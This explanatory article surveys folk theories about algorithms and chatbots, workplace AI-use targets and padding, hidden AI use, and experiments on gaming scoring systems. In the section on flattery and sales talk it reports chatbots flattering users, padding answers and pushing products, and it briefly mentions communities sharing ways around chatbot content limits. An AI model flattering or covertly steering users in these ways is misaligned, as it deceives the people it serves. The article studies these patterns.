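Users share a lot of informal advice on how to word a prompt. Some people say "please", and others promise a tip or make a threat. In late 2023 a programmer reported online that ChatGPT wrote longer answers if she offered it $200. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Other users tell the chatbot to take a deep breath, a phrase that helped one model with school maths in a Google DeepMind experiment.

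Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students in London use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Almost every student had a strategy for writing prompts, and many of these strategies contradicted each other. Some students gave as much detail as possible because they thought detailed questions got detailed answers, while others kept prompts short so that Copilot wouldn't miss things, as they thought it did in long ones. They had learned their strategies from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned Microsoft's own guidance. One student, who had often searched online for prompts, had learned to begin by telling the chatbot to assume it was an expert.

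Companies also write role-play openings like this in system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) analysed collections of these prompts and found that more than 40% of the passages in prompts for specialised chatbots dealt with the chatbot's role and identity. Professionals also try emotional appeals. In early 2025, users found that the files of Windsurf, a programming assistant, contained a prompt telling the model it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. An employee said the prompt was an experiment and not part of the working product.

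People can also be polite without believing in the folklore. One student in Viana and colleagues' study was sometimes rude when a chatbot kept misunderstanding, felt bad about it, and made a point of saying "please" and "thank you", while knowing that this didn't improve the answers. The student wasn't trying to influence the system, so this isn't a ritual in the sense used here. Twenty of the 36 students switched between treating the chatbot as a tool and treating it as something like a person.

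### Built-in assistants and hidden instructions

The students in Seymour and colleagues' study mostly thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This folk theory was roughly right, because Copilot ran a Bing search and based its answers on what it found. The students were less sure how it picked sources. Most said "popularity", but some meant the top search results, and others meant the sites with the most clicks, the statements that appeared most often, or the answers other users had liked.

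The theory also led the students to trust citations too much. When one student asked about the drawbacks of eating thyme, Copilot cited a website about "SAGE & THYME", a training course on talking to people in distress. The student noticed the mismatch only after the interviewer asked what the site was about. Most students saw no need to open the links because seeing a citation was reassuring enough. Those who wanted to check an answer usually turned to a search engine, which could return the same pages Copilot had used and repeat any mistakes in them.

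Many also believed that repeating a question later would produce the same answer as long as the sources hadn't changed. But chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so answers can vary even when nothing else does. When Copilot failed, the students often blamed their own wording.

Because system prompts are usually hidden, a user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether it came from the model, their own prompt or the company's system prompt. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, of whom about 12% hadn't known that system prompts existed, 43% had known and 45% had suspected it. The survey explained system prompts with examples, so some of those who "suspected" may only have found the idea plausible after reading about it. About 89% wanted at least some access to system prompts, although most accepted that publishing them could create security risks. About 79% wanted some control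 over them, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

Some online communities share ways around chatbots' content limits. Their motives include annoyance at needless refusals and curiosity about the hidden rules. One participant became curious about the rules when a chatbot refused innocent requests.

### Flattery and sales talk

Users who suspect a chatbot of manipulating them can also try to work around that. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people 11 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same request, but one contained a pattern the researchers considered manipulative. Participants didn't know about this design, but the interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative.

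Thirty-one of the 34 noticed when a chatbot recommended particular products in answer to a question about bedroom lighting, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery and 19 noticed needless padding. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, where nobody asks users about a reply or shows them a neutral one for comparison. Some users may also have reasonably disagreed that a reply was manipulative. For example, only 15 objected to a reply that obscured its sources, and it isn't obvious that this counts as manipulation.

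People who missed the patterns often saw praise as politeness and long answers as thoroughness, or assumed that chatbots just worked this way. One said she would immediately believe a chatbot that put her in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Some enjoyed flattery even after recognising it. Chatbots can learn to flatter from users' ratings, so the company may not have planned it.

Participants suggested simple countermeasures: telling the chatbot that they didn't want to buy anything, asking for just the facts, or checking one-sided answers elsewhere. Users can easily test the first by seeing whether the adverts stop. Political slant is harder to deal with because, as one participant pointed out, users can't avoid what they don't notice. Many felt there was little they could do except stop using the chatbot. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and Shi and colleagues did not observe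 whether they would act on their answers.

### Keeping a companion the same

The most elaborate routines come from people who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner. In 2025 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed 1,506 popular posts from the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. More posters said their relationship grew out of practical use, such as help with writing, than said they had sought one. Many posts were about how to cope when an update changed a companion's personality.

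Users in such communities share methods for keeping a persona stable. They describe its character, its way of speaking and the history of the relationship in the chatbot's settings or at the start of each new conversation. Some save transcripts, or ask the chatbot to write a summary of itself for the next session. After an update, many use set greetings or questions to check whether their companion is still there.

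Describing the character to the chatbot gives users real control, because a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on the text it receives. A good description will usually bring back much of the character, though a new model may interpret it differently. The test questions are less reliable, because a chatbot that has just read a summary of the relationship can say it remembers everything, whichever model produced the answer.

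Users of Replika, a companion app, coined "post-update blues" for a period after an update when their companion seemed cold or forgetful. They often advised each other to be patient until the companion settled down. This advice may sometimes have been right, if the company was fixing problems in the meantime. But, as with the Indonesian drivers' account therapy, some companions would have seemed better after a while anyway.

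Users can't use a script to restore a feature that the company has removed. In February 2023, Replika stopped its chatbots from doing erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions and found that many felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the old one. A month later, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

A larger protest followed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign. Some users had built their work around the old model, and others were emotionally attached to it. Many were angrier because OpenAI had taken away the choice without asking them. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users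 still chose it each day. The share must have been higher among people who could choose it, because most users had no access to it.

Forums over-represent heavy users. Suppose a forum has 100 members who post every day and 900 who post once a month. The daily posters will write about 3,000 posts a month and the others 900, so a tenth of the members produce more than three-quarters of the posts. People who use a chatbot occasionally and never join a forum don't appear. A researcher who collects the most popular posts will also get the most dramatic ones.

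Samples recruited directly also skew toward frequent users. Shi and colleagues accepted only people who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month, and all of their participants were under 30. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 44% used AI daily or more and only 9% monthly or less. Heavy users are the right people to ask which tricks exist, but they are probably a poor guide to how many people use those tricks or what beginners believe.

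### Control and ritual

Unpredictable systems encourage people to experiment, which produces both useful techniques and rituals. For *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, De, Cotter and colleagues interviewed 14 creators of "meant for you" videos. They cite earlier research that links the idea that algorithms are magical to the algorithms' unpredictability and hidden workings.

Suppose a chatbot gives a good answer 60% of the time, whether or not the user is polite. If a thousand people get a bad answer, add "please" and try again, about 600 will get a good one. The word will seem to have worked for most of the people who tried it, even though it had no effect. Some of the 600 will post about the trick, while the other 400 will have little to report.

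Now suppose the phrase raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. A user would need to try about 350 prompts with the phrase and 350 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and almost nobody does that in everyday use. If supplying a missing document raises the rate from 10% to 90%, about five tries of each kind are enough. Ordinary users can therefore detect large effects but rarely small ones, and prompt folklore survives mainly where the effects are small or absent.

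The tactics that give people the most control tend to have results they can see quickly. These include pasting in the relevant facts, telling a chatbot to stop recommending products, and no longer using it for tasks it does badly. Checking an answer against an independent source can prevent a mistake from doing harm, though it doesn't change the chatbot. For creators, asking a few dozen subscribers whether a video reached them provides better evidence than a single view count.

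Some tricks may work at first and then persist as rituals after they stop working. A phrase that helped an old model may do nothing for its successor, and users often aren't told what has changed. In July 2025, xAI edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in one week. A user who had found a way to get balanced answers from Grok at the start of that week might have needed a new one by the end.

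It can still be reasonable to keep up a doubtful ritual like typing "please", because it takes a second and even a small chance of a better answer may justify it. Believing that there is always a right way to ask does more harm. The students who blamed their own wording for Copilot's failures had less reason to report them, and a company that relied on complaints would have overestimated how well the assistant worked.

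## Company records and surveys of AI use at work

Employers can count how many people use a trick more easily than interviewers can, because a workplace chatbot can log every query. But many employers set targets for how much their staff use AI, which gives staff a reason to inflate their logged use. The logs may also miss workers who use AI without telling anyone. Most of what researchers know about these workers comes from surveys.

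### Two hundred queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a Chinese medical-device company it calls MedTech Corp. In March 2025, the company gave its sales, research, support and administrative staff an assistant built on DeepSeek's language models and tuned on company documents. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. By the end of the month, only 14.8% of these employees had tried it.

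The company then required all of them, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a warning the first time and faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for missing it again. The query count was a proxy for useful work with the assistant.

The mandate seems to have led more employees to try the assistant. The share who had ever used it reached 46% by the end of April and 59% by the end of June, when two in five still hadn't submitted a query despite the threat of a fine. Every branch got the mandate at the same time, so there is no comparison group, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a sudden rise.

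People who used the assistant mostly aimed for 200 queries a month. Counting each person once for each month of use, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, including those who submitted fewer than 200. They also submitted more queries near the end of the month. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7–8% for each of the last few days.

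Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and used a language model to judge whether each one was related to the employee's job. The model's judgements agreed closely with those of human readers on a sample of 1,000. They found that 31% of queries either repeated one of the employee's earlier queries that month word for word or had nothing to do with work. Employees asked for a groom's wedding speech and a logic puzzle for a fourth-grader, and one asked whether cooking deep-sea fish in an air fryer destroys the omega-3.

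The 31% is only a rough measure of gaming. The groom may really have wanted a speech, and some people repeat a question hoping for a better answer. But an employee can also pad the count with sensible questions about medical devices without needing the answers, and the researchers' method would count those as work.

### What went away when the target fell

In July 2025, headquarters halved the target to 100 after branches complained that 200 took too much time. It did so without looking at the queries. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches weren't sure whether to act on it. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

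This muddle let the researchers use a method known as difference-in-differences. Suppose one branch switches and its average falls from 110 queries to 70, while a branch that keeps the old target falls from 100 to 90 over the same months. The second branch gives an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the effect of switching is (70 − 110) − (90 − 100) = −30. Gong and colleagues did this for all branches and months together by fitting the equation

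*Y* = *α* + *λ* + *β* × *LowerTarget* + *ε*

where *Y* is one employee's queries in one month, *α* covers whatever is constant about that employee, and *λ* covers whatever affected the whole company that month. *LowerTarget* is 1 if the employee's branch has switched and 0 if it hasn't, so *β* is the effect of switching. The last term, *ε*, is whatever the others leave unexplained.

| Outcome, per employee per month | Effect of the lower target | 95% confidence interval |
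|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Other, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to 7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | roughly 1% to 15% |

Total query volume fell by 30%, and a drop in repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of this. Padding continued, with 11% of users now submitting exactly 100 queries and 18% of queries still repeated or off-task.

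The employees who had been submitting close to 200 queries cut about 39 repeated or off-task ones a month. They also cut about 20 that looked like work, though some of those were probably padding too. Everyone else submitted about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones, perhaps because 100 seemed achievable.

The rise in sales fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a weaker reward for the measured task leaves more effort for the others, but the rise is surprisingly large. If a padded query takes two minutes, sales staff saved about an hour a month. Based on the paper's figures for how sales vary with each kind of query, 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries are associated with only about 0.7% more sales. The lower target may have helped in another way, such as by stopping an end-of-month rush for queries that interfered with selling. Otherwise, the true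 effect is probably near the bottom of the interval, or something else improved in the same branches.

The last possibility is hard to rule out because the branches chose when to switch. The method removes any fixed difference between branches, but not the effect of a manager who both lowered the target and reorganised the sales team in July. Trends before the switch were similar, and a branch's size and earlier AI use didn't predict when it switched. With 42 branches, though, these checks would detect only large differences. For example, branches that later switched averaged 88 queries per employee before the change and the rest averaged 67, but this gap was not statistically significant.

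The sales figures also cover only about 500 people in eight branches, although leaving out any one branch made little difference. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend over time, the estimated loss of work-related queries grew from 2.7 to 8.7, so the lower target may have eliminated some useful queries. The evidence that the lower target mostly removed padding is much stronger, at least for this company. The study doesn't show whether 100 was the best target, or what would have happened with no target.

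### Tokenmaxxing

In 2026, American technology companies measured AI use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, often to look productive.

A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude. The Information's April report, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, describes employees competing to become a "Session Immortal" or a "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company's roughly 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after The Information's report, and Meta said it hadn't asked for this.

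The top user averaged 281 billion tokens, about 400 times the company average. Those tokens could have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price Munis uses. If this person were on a team with 19 average users, the team would appear to use about 21 times as much AI per head as the rest of Meta. One person who leaves agents running can therefore make a team's figures meaningless.

Amazon's staff had a similar ranking, Kirorank, based on activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. Some employees ran agents on unnecessary tasks to climb it. Token use was not supposed to count in performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching it anyway (Fortune, 2026). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. This employee acted out of fear, much like the staff at MedTech, while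 those chasing titles at Meta may have done it for fun.

Amazon shut Kirorank down in May, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Several employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost.

High token use can reflect real work rather than padding. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Some other advocates of high token use had a financial interest in it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that produce tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

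By July, companies were retreating because of the bills. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) quotes Bain consultant Jue Wang as saying that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At $200 per developer per month, a company with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month, which managers had not planned for. Some companies began sending easy queries to cheaper models, which makes padding less expensive but doesn't remove the reason for it.

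In October, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. An accompanying memo called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures and warned against turning them into targets. It also asked engineers to tell their managers when AI doesn't help, describing such a result as "a finding, not a failing" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

But Amazon kept the measures. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that Amazon defends them in the memo by saying they have correlated well with the results that matter, and that it still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. The company has also adopted a measure of how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code, which should be harder to pad than a token count.

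The correlation, even if real, is weak support for judging people by their token use. Engineers who get more done may use more tokens because they have more work in progress, and the correlation will weaken if others start padding their usage to keep up. The memo advises managers to find out why the lightest users use so little and whether the heaviest users deliver more. Checking on heavy users is a sensible way to catch padding, but checking on light users could encourage it, since running an agent overnight is easier than explaining to a manager why AI doesn't help.

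Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, asked about AI use in its performance reviews. *Shopify CEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, later said the answers "didn't matter" and that the question itself can give a company a reputation to live up to. Such a question may change behaviour even if nobody uses the answers, but staff who think the answers affect their reviews still have the same reason to exaggerate their AI use.

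These reports establish that padding happened at large companies and that some managers knew about it, but they can't show how common it was. Gong and colleagues make the same criticism of press coverage, and their study is the only one here that counts padded queries.

### Hidden use

Some workers use AI more than their employers know. The largest source on this is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers. Of the workers who used AI, 57% said they had avoided revealing it or had presented AI-generated content as their own. In Australia the figure was 51%, according to Human Resources Director's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*.

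The share of workers who hide their AI use ranges from roughly 30% to 57%, depending on who is counted. Among workers who use AI intentionally, 57% said they hide it, but this includes people who answered "rarely". Without them, the share is about 40%. If the 27% of workers who never use AI intentionally are also counted, the two shares fall to about 42% and roughly 30%.

Earlier surveys by software companies produced similar percentages with quite different questions. Microsoft and LinkedIn published one in 2024, as did Slack, which makes a workplace messaging app.

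| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers who use AI | Has ever hidden AI use or passed off its output as their own | 57% |
| Microsoft and LinkedIn | People who use AI at work | Is reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks | 52% |
| Slack | Desk workers | Would be uncomfortable telling a manager they had used AI for common tasks | 48% |

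Only the Melbourne survey asked what people had done. People who feel reluctant to admit using AI can still admit it, and people who have never used it can imagine being uncomfortable. The agreement between the three is therefore mostly a coincidence.

The sponsors also have commercial interests. KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it benefits if employers worry about uncontrolled use. Microsoft sells employers an approved assistant, and its report emphasized the finding that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. These interests may affect which numbers make the headlines, but they don't make the numbers wrong, and university researchers led the Melbourne survey.

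Workers who use outside AI tools aren't necessarily breaking a rule. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of workers who used AI used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, with some using both. Only 34% of workers said their employer had a policy to guide the use of generative AI, while 6% said it had a ban, 41% said it had no policy, and 19% didn't know. This may help explain why 56% of AI users had used it without knowing whether they were allowed to. Of the same group, 44% said they had broken a policy or guideline, and 48% had put company information such as sales or customer data into a public tool.

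This kind of misuse was most common where employers had banned generative AI, at 67%, against 33% where there was no policy, which the report cites as a sign that bans may not work. But the percentages cover only people who use AI, so they leave out most workers who obey a ban. Suppose a ban persuades 70 of a company's 100 employees to stop using AI, and 20 of the other 30 upload something they shouldn't. The rate among users is 67%, but only 20 employees have done it. At a company without a ban, where 80 of 100 employees use AI and a third of them upload such material, about 27 have. Employers may also introduce bans because staff have already leaked something.

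### Why people hide it

The Melbourne survey contains only hints about why employees keep quiet about using AI. Almost half worried about being left behind if they didn't use it, but that only explains why they use it. In the Microsoft survey, 53% of people who used AI at work worried that using it on important tasks made them look replaceable. Slack's respondents most often said that using AI felt like cheating, or that they might seem lazy or less competent.

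Workers have some reason to worry about being seen to use AI. In experiments published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged a worker who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than one who got other help or none. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. A worker whose manager tracks token use and whose colleagues look down on AI therefore has a reason both to run up a high count on the official tool and to keep quiet about which parts of a report it wrote.

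Norms about disclosure are still unsettled. Many people would see no need to mention that a chatbot had tidied up an email, just as they wouldn't mention using a spellchecker. But the Melbourne question about presenting AI content as one's own could cover such an email as well as an entire report, so some of the 57% may not think they have hidden anything. Graduate students in the study by Viana and colleagues similarly drew the line in different places, depending on who would read the text.

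People may agree more about work that burdens others. Osmonbekov reports that Lütke, who had told Shopify's staff to treat AI as a baseline expectation, now complains about "slop grenades", meaning AI-written emails and code that take colleagues longer to review. The couriers similarly condemned tricks that hurt other couriers more than tricks that broke company rules. In the Melbourne survey, 63% had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately, while 47% said they had used it in ways that could be considered inappropriate. People may judge themselves more leniently, but the gap could also arise because dozens of colleagues can see or hear about the same employee's careless use.

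### Why the two errors don't cancel out

Padding makes official figures too high, and hidden use makes them too low. A company might hope that the two roughly balance, but they needn't occur in the same places. Suppose the sales department has a query target, while the lawyers prefer a public chatbot that their employer hasn't approved:

| Department | Logged queries | Of which padding | Hidden queries | Real use |
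|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 20,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Legal | 8,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 16,500 |

The company logged 28,000 queries, close to the real total of 29,500. In the log, sales staff appear to use AI two and a half times as much as the lawyers, but they actually use it less. Managers might send the lawyers on a training course they don't need and never learn that confidential contracts are going into a public chatbot.

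The same errors distort studies of whether AI helps. If the "light users" in a comparison include people who rely on another chatbot, and the "heavy users" include people who pad their usage, the two groups will look more alike than they should, and the comparison could miss a real benefit. MedTech's logs also cover only the company's own assistant, and some of the employees who had never tried it by June may have been using a public chatbot.

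An employer could estimate padding by reading a sample of queries, and hidden use by running an anonymous survey. Even in an anonymous survey, people may under-report things they aren't proud of, as the University of Melbourne and KPMG acknowledge. Reading queries can expose personal messages, such as one that a MedTech employee typed into the assistant about lost friendships and wanting to start over. People who know that someone at work may read such messages have a good reason to take them to a chatbot their employer can't see, and they may take their work questions there too.

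## Controlled experiments on adapting to algorithms

Experiments can test whether a belief about an algorithm changes what people do and whether their tricks work, which interviews and company logs are poor at showing. So far, experiments show fairly clearly that people adapt to what they believe, but there is much less evidence that adapting helps them.

### Rating songs for the algorithm

For their 2024 experiment, Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online to use a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They analysed 657 of them, leaving out people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. The experiment went as follows:

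1. The researchers told a random half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like.
2. Everyone listened for five minutes, using the player as they would use Spotify.
3. Before a second five-minute session, each participant got one of three messages at random. One said that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long people listened to each song. The third gave no information about the algorithm.
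4. Participants then answered a survey about the experiment and their habits on real platforms.

The songs were random throughout, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from one group getting better music.

People who believed likes and dislikes counted most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed listening time counted most. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give 1.8.) The group with no information fell in between. People who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more. Frequent users of music services, who probably care more about good recommendations, responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations than occasional users did.

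Participants sometimes do what they think the researchers want, so they might like more songs simply because they were told that likes matter. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation. Each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, so it was hard to guess that the researchers were comparing people with and without a promise of recommendations. People told about listening time also rated fewer songs than the uninformed group, although their instructions never mentioned ratings. Finally, the promise led people under 35 mainly to skip more songs and older people mainly to rate more, whereas a wish to please should have affected both groups in the same way.

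The drop in ratings is the most convincing of these points. The age pattern is weaker evidence because only the difference in skipping was statistically significant. Participants who heard that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm might also have rated more songs just to give the researchers useful data.

There was no clear sign that the messages about the algorithm had more effect on participants who expected recommendations than on those who expected none. This doesn't fit the theory of strategic users well, because only people who expect recommendations have a reason to care which signals the algorithm uses. Some participants may have been following habits from Spotify, as the researchers suggest, or may have treated the message as an instruction.

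In the survey, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour on real platforms, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to hear similar bands. Others kept several YouTube accounts or used private browsing so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. The 47% figure is rough because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, with results that varied widely.

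Because the songs were random, the experiment couldn't test whether rating more of them would have led to better recommendations.

### Impressing an AI assessor

Job applicants often know even less about the software that assesses them than Spotify users know about Spotify's. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 people. They suspected that many people share a folk theory that AI rewards analytical thinking and gives little credit for emotion or intuition.

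In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). In another study, which added a group with no assessor, people described themselves as more analytical for a human assessor than for none, and as most analytical for an AI (average scores were 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI).

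Exaggerating in an imaginary application has no consequences, so the researchers also offered a real prize, a place in an exclusive pool of research participants. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10, if they took the top four places, to 26, if they took the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for people who expected a person, a modest difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

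To test whether the folk theory caused the shift, Goergen and colleagues tried to weaken it. In a study of 2,321 people, some of those facing an algorithm first had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong. Their median was 20, the same as for people facing a human, compared with 18 for people who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In a further study, the researchers told people that it was wrong to think algorithms couldn't process emotion and intuition. Those participants presented themselves as even less analytical than people facing a human, but they may have taken the message partly as a hint about what to write. The first exercise is better evidence that the belief itself changes behaviour, because it never mentioned analysis or intuition.

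The researchers calculate that if an employer required an analytical score above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of these participants' results would probably have differed anyway, since they gave the two sets of answers days apart. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it.

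None of this shows that applicants gain by sounding analytical. An employer's software may reward something else, and a nursing applicant who plays down their empathy because of a false folk theory could miss out on the job.

### Paying people to fool a score

In Kenya, many lenders use software to decide who gets a small loan, based on how applicants use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, retell a news story about a swindler who studied one lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. The researchers built an app that collected similar data and recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Regulations kept them from making loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead. There were three kinds of week:

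- In control weeks, participants used their phones as normal. The researchers used these data to train a standard rule that guessed characteristics such as income.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour.
- In complex weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings ($10) if the app guessed, for example, that they were a high earner. Some saw the formula and had a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. Others knew only the goal.

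Participants who knew only the goal were bad at gaming the score. Under the standard income rule, they earned money for outgoing calls and lost money for outgoing texts, yet they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts. Neither change was statistically significant. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% for participants who saw the formula. Most of the individual estimates were imprecise, but the difference between the groups suggests that acting on a hunch about a score can be no better than guessing.

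The researchers then used the simple weeks to design a rule that would hold up when people knew it. Suppose a rule pays *β* cents for each unit of some behaviour. A person who would naturally do *x*₀ units does *x* instead, and finds each further change harder than the last. Their payoff is

*βx* − ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)²

where *c* measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The best choice is *x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*. The standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, and *c* for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. A call earned more, 0.625 cents, but calls are harder to change, with a *c* of 0.48, so it predicts only about one extra call.

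If everybody sent 11 fewer texts, the designer could simply adjust for it. But people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. A low number of texts might therefore mean a high income or just skill at gaming. A standard rule uses the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The researchers' robust rule uses the weights that fit best after people have responded to them, which means choosing *α* and *β* to minimise the average of

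(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *β*/*c*))²

where *y* is the correct payment and *α* is a fixed amount. For income, this reduced the deduction per text from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and left the payment per call nearly the same.

The table shows the typical error in the payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess:

| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
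| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula raised the error by 23%. When people saw the robust formula instead, the error was only 9.3% higher than when the standard formula was hidden. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%. Still, the results weaken the argument that companies must keep their scoring rules secret, because a designer who plans for gaming can avoid much of the error that disclosure adds.

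Neither rule was accurate, however. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The benefit of the robust rule might be larger or smaller with a score that predicts well.

Companies often prefer to retrain a rule after people have gamed it. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining only alternated between two bad rules. The robust rule had an error of about 7. The researchers chose this example to show how bad the problem can get, so it is weak evidence about typical cases.

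A drawback of the robust method is that someone has to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the team asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their predictions underestimated how hard the behaviours were to change, but the implied difficulties correlated well with the measured ones. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* instead tests estimates of difficulty based on hypothetical survey questions. According to the model, a rule built on the survey answers would have achieved about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

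### Politeness, threats and tips

Unlike the Kenyans with a calculator, who could check what one fewer text was worth, chatbot users can't look up the effect of "please". *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) draws on linguistics to argue that politeness isn't needed, because people soften requests to protect each other's "face", or social standing, and a chatbot has none. This is a good reason not to expect hurt feelings, but "please" could still affect the answer, because chatbots learn from human writing, in which polite questions may more often precede careful answers.

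In March 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published a test of whether politeness affects the accuracy of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They asked each model 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times per wording, including one version that began with "please" and another that began with "I order you". Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, but made little difference overall. In August 2025, they published a similar test of threats and tips on several OpenAI and Google models, with prompts that included a threat to kick a puppy and an offer of a trillion dollars. Neither threats nor tips generally had a significant effect on accuracy, contrary to Sergey Brin's claim that threats help. On individual questions, however, changing the wording could raise or lower accuracy by tens of percentage points.

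A smaller study from October 2025, by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar, seemed to show that rudeness helps. GPT-4o got 84.8% of answers right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. The study used 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two, and a different set might have reversed it.

These tests measured whether answers were correct, but some of the folklore is about length. The programmer who offered ChatGPT $200 reported longer answers, not more accurate ones. Wording may well affect length. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that non-polite prompts lead to longer outputs, and estimates that switching from all-polite to non-polite prompts would add $369,000 a day in revenue. That seems to conflict with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that users' politeness costs the company tens of millions of dollars. Both could be true, because a "please"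 inside a request may shorten one answer, while a separate "thank you" makes the chatbot produce another.

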